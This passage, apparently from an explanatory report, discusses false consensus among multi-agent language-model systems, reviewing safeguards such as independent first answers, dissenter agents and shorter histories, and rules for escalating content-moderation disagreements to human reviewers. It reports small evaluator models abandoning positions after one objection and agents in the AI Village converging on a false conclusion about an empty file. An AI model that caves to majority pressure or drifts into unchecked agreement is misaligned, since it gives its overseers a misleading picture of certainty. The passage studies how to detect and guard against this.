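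Giving faithful evaluators more weight reduced concentration to 40.8% on the child welfare question but raised it to 26.6% on the housing question. It rose on housing because the two most faithful perspectives both tended to favour deregulation. An organisation that weights votes by the quality of their reasoning may therefore lose some of the variety it wanted. The study recommends reporting the results with and without the weights.

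Three earlier attempts to make the evaluators reconsider their choices failed. When they saw everyone's criticisms, they often switched to whichever option nobody had criticised. When they saw criticism only from an opposing perspective, they still changed sides too easily. When they reread their own reasoning instead, they changed no votes in ten trials. These small models either kept their position or gave it up completely, and showed no sign of considering an objection and rejecting it.

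Larger models may handle objections better, but the study did not test them as evaluators. It also covered only two policy questions, used one model for the comparison, and gave three of the seven evaluators the same security perspective. The study is good evidence that using one small model for every role can produce false agreement, but weaker evidence about how much mixing larger models would help.

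### Which safeguards work?

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) recommends several ways to prevent false consensus besides mixing models and prompts. One is to have each agent give its first answer before seeing the others' answers. The framework cites no experiment for this, but Choi and colleagues found that votes on independent first answers usually did at least as well as votes after debate. Voting independently doesn't help with errors the agents already share, and agents with different information still need to talk afterwards.

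The framework also suggests varying the order in which agents speak, so that the same agent doesn't always influence the rest. Order can matter. In the maze task, o3 and a weaker model did better when o3 spoke first. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, give the example of two planning agents whose final strategy may depend on which of them makes the first proposal. But the framework cites no test of varying the order, and doing so in the maze task would have meant letting the weaker model start half the time.

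There is more direct evidence for adding an agent assigned to dissent. Zhu and colleagues tested this, as well as asking agents to reflect on their positions and shortening the context so that agents pay less attention to a repeated majority answer. A dissenter may help a correct minority prevail, but it can also talk a group out of the right answer. That would be a particular risk with small models like those in *Preserving Disagreement*, which could change sides after a single objection.

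The last safeguard is to limit how much of the conversation agents can see. The framework cites research in which false consensus grew gradually over many rounds, so a shorter history should help by showing agents fewer repetitions of the majority view. But it can also leave out useful evidence or a convention the agents had agreed on. A summary might preserve these if it records who had evidence and not just what most agents believed.

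These measures might not have helped the AI Village agents after they found the empty file. They needed someone to check where the file came from, and a rule that the result of that check overrides their consensus. The framework recommends recording the source of shared files and regularly checking important claims against information from outside the group.

### When is disagreement worth preserving?

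Research on people makes a stronger case for discussion. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) draws on philosophy, psychology and organisational research to explain how disagreement can improve a group's knowledge. It covers disagreement among the people who develop AI, such as those who label data or look for a model's weaknesses, not among AI agents.

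They argue that disagreement is most useful when a task is complex or uncertain, or depends on particular experience. Such tasks include many questions with right answers. Suppose five people evaluate a model, and only one knows that someone could combine its output with another dataset to identify private individuals. A majority vote would discard her warning, but in a discussion she could persuade the others.

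People who expect someone to challenge them prepare better reasons and look harder for flaws in the other side's case. Disagreement can be useful even when nobody changes their mind. For example, if experts disagree about how to label certain posts, anyone using a system trained on those labels should be less confident in it.

Fazelpour and Fleisher don't think every minority view deserves protection. They also warn against assuming that someone has relevant knowledge just because they belong to a particular group. A similar caution applies to AI agents in assigned roles, because telling a model to act as a doctor does not give it a doctor's years of experience treating patients.

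This helps explain why discussion can work well for people and poorly for copies of one model. The privacy expert knows something her colleagues don't, but five copies with the same facts have much less new information to share. Before starting a debate between AI agents, a developer should therefore check whether any of them has knowledge, tools or evidence that the others lack.

Discussion also takes time and can cause friction. To reduce both, Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest limiting who talks to whom, or asking people to submit reasons with their judgements even if they never meet. Choi and colleagues tested a version of the first idea on AI agents by letting each see only some of the others' answers. After two rounds, average accuracy differed from that of full debate by less than one percentage point. Collecting reasons may be more useful, because it can help show what a disagreement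 is about.

### When to call a person

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, published in June 2026, uses agents' reasons to decide what should happen next. It compares the text of their explanations and checks whether enough of them reached the same decision. This gives four possible states, each with its own default action:

| | Agents mostly agree on the decision | Agents disagree on the decision |
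|---|---|---|
| **Similar reasons** | Decide automatically | Escalate to a person |
| **Different reasons** | Decide automatically, but keep the different explanations | Look for more context |

When agents disagree about a post but give similar reasons, they probably understand it the same way and have different priorities. More information is unlikely to settle the disagreement, which is a reason to escalate the post to a person. If their reasons also differ, they may have interpreted the post differently, so it makes sense to look for context first. The moderation agents in the opening example gave similar reasons for different decisions, so the post would go to a person.

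Other rules can override these defaults. A case goes to a person if the risk is high or the law requires it, even if every agent agrees. If the risk is low and human review is expensive, the system can accept the most popular decision and record the disagreement.

The larger test in *Knowing When to Escalate*, for a conference in November 2026, applied the same four states to 1,000 posts. At least four of the five agents had to choose the same decision to count as agreeing. The researchers then compared the states with how much people had disagreed when rating the posts:

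| Reasons and decisions | Posts | Average disagreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| **Different reasons, same decision** | 197 | 0.34 |
| **Similar reasons, same decision** | 41 | 0.59 |
| **Different reasons, different decisions** | 635 | 0.73 |
| **Similar reasons, different decisions** | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about the posts that the rules would escalate, which supports the basic idea. But the difference between the last two groups was small, and a split decision was a warning sign whatever the agents' reasons.

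The results give less support to the rule for automatic decisions. When the agents made the same decision, people disagreed more if the agents' reasons were similar than if they were different. There were only 41 such posts, but the June study found the same pattern in a smaller sample from the same collection. Agents that agree for similar reasons may share a blind spot, so agreement for different reasons is better grounds for confidence.

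The four states can also be used to identify the quarter of posts that people disagreed about most. They had an F1 score of 0.59 on this task, compared with 0.50 for a measure of how evenly the agents' votes were split. An F1 score is high only if a method finds most of these posts without flagging many others. Results were similar with three different models. When all five agents had identical instructions, the four states' score fell to 0.50, so the method relied on giving the agents different perspectives.

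Even the better method raises many false alarms. In the June study of 600 posts, it found 84.5% of the posts with high disagreement, but only 40.1% of the posts it flagged had high disagreement. About a third of all the posts did, so the method must have flagged roughly 420 to find about 170 of them. Reviewers would have to read about 2.5 flagged posts to find one with high disagreement, compared with three if they picked posts at random.

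Both studies chose posts to cover different levels of human disagreement, so a platform with mostly harmless posts would probably flag a smaller share. But even a small share can be a lot of work. If a platform gets 100,000 posts a day and escalates 5% of them, reviewing each for two minutes takes about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. With too few reviewers, posts wait longer or get less attention, and reviewers may start approving whatever the majority of agents suggests.

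Using several agents also costs money, since five agents must write 5,000 judgements for 1,000 posts before any debate. A platform could save money by having one agent handle routine posts and using the full panel only when the stakes are high or the first agent is uncertain, but it would then miss some of the first agent's confident mistakes. Hu, Dong and colleagues propose a similar division of work, in which AI moderators oversee routine operation and people handle ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases.

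Some decisions, such as which way to pull over for an ambulance, can't wait for a reviewer, but a platform can usually wait an hour before recommending a post.
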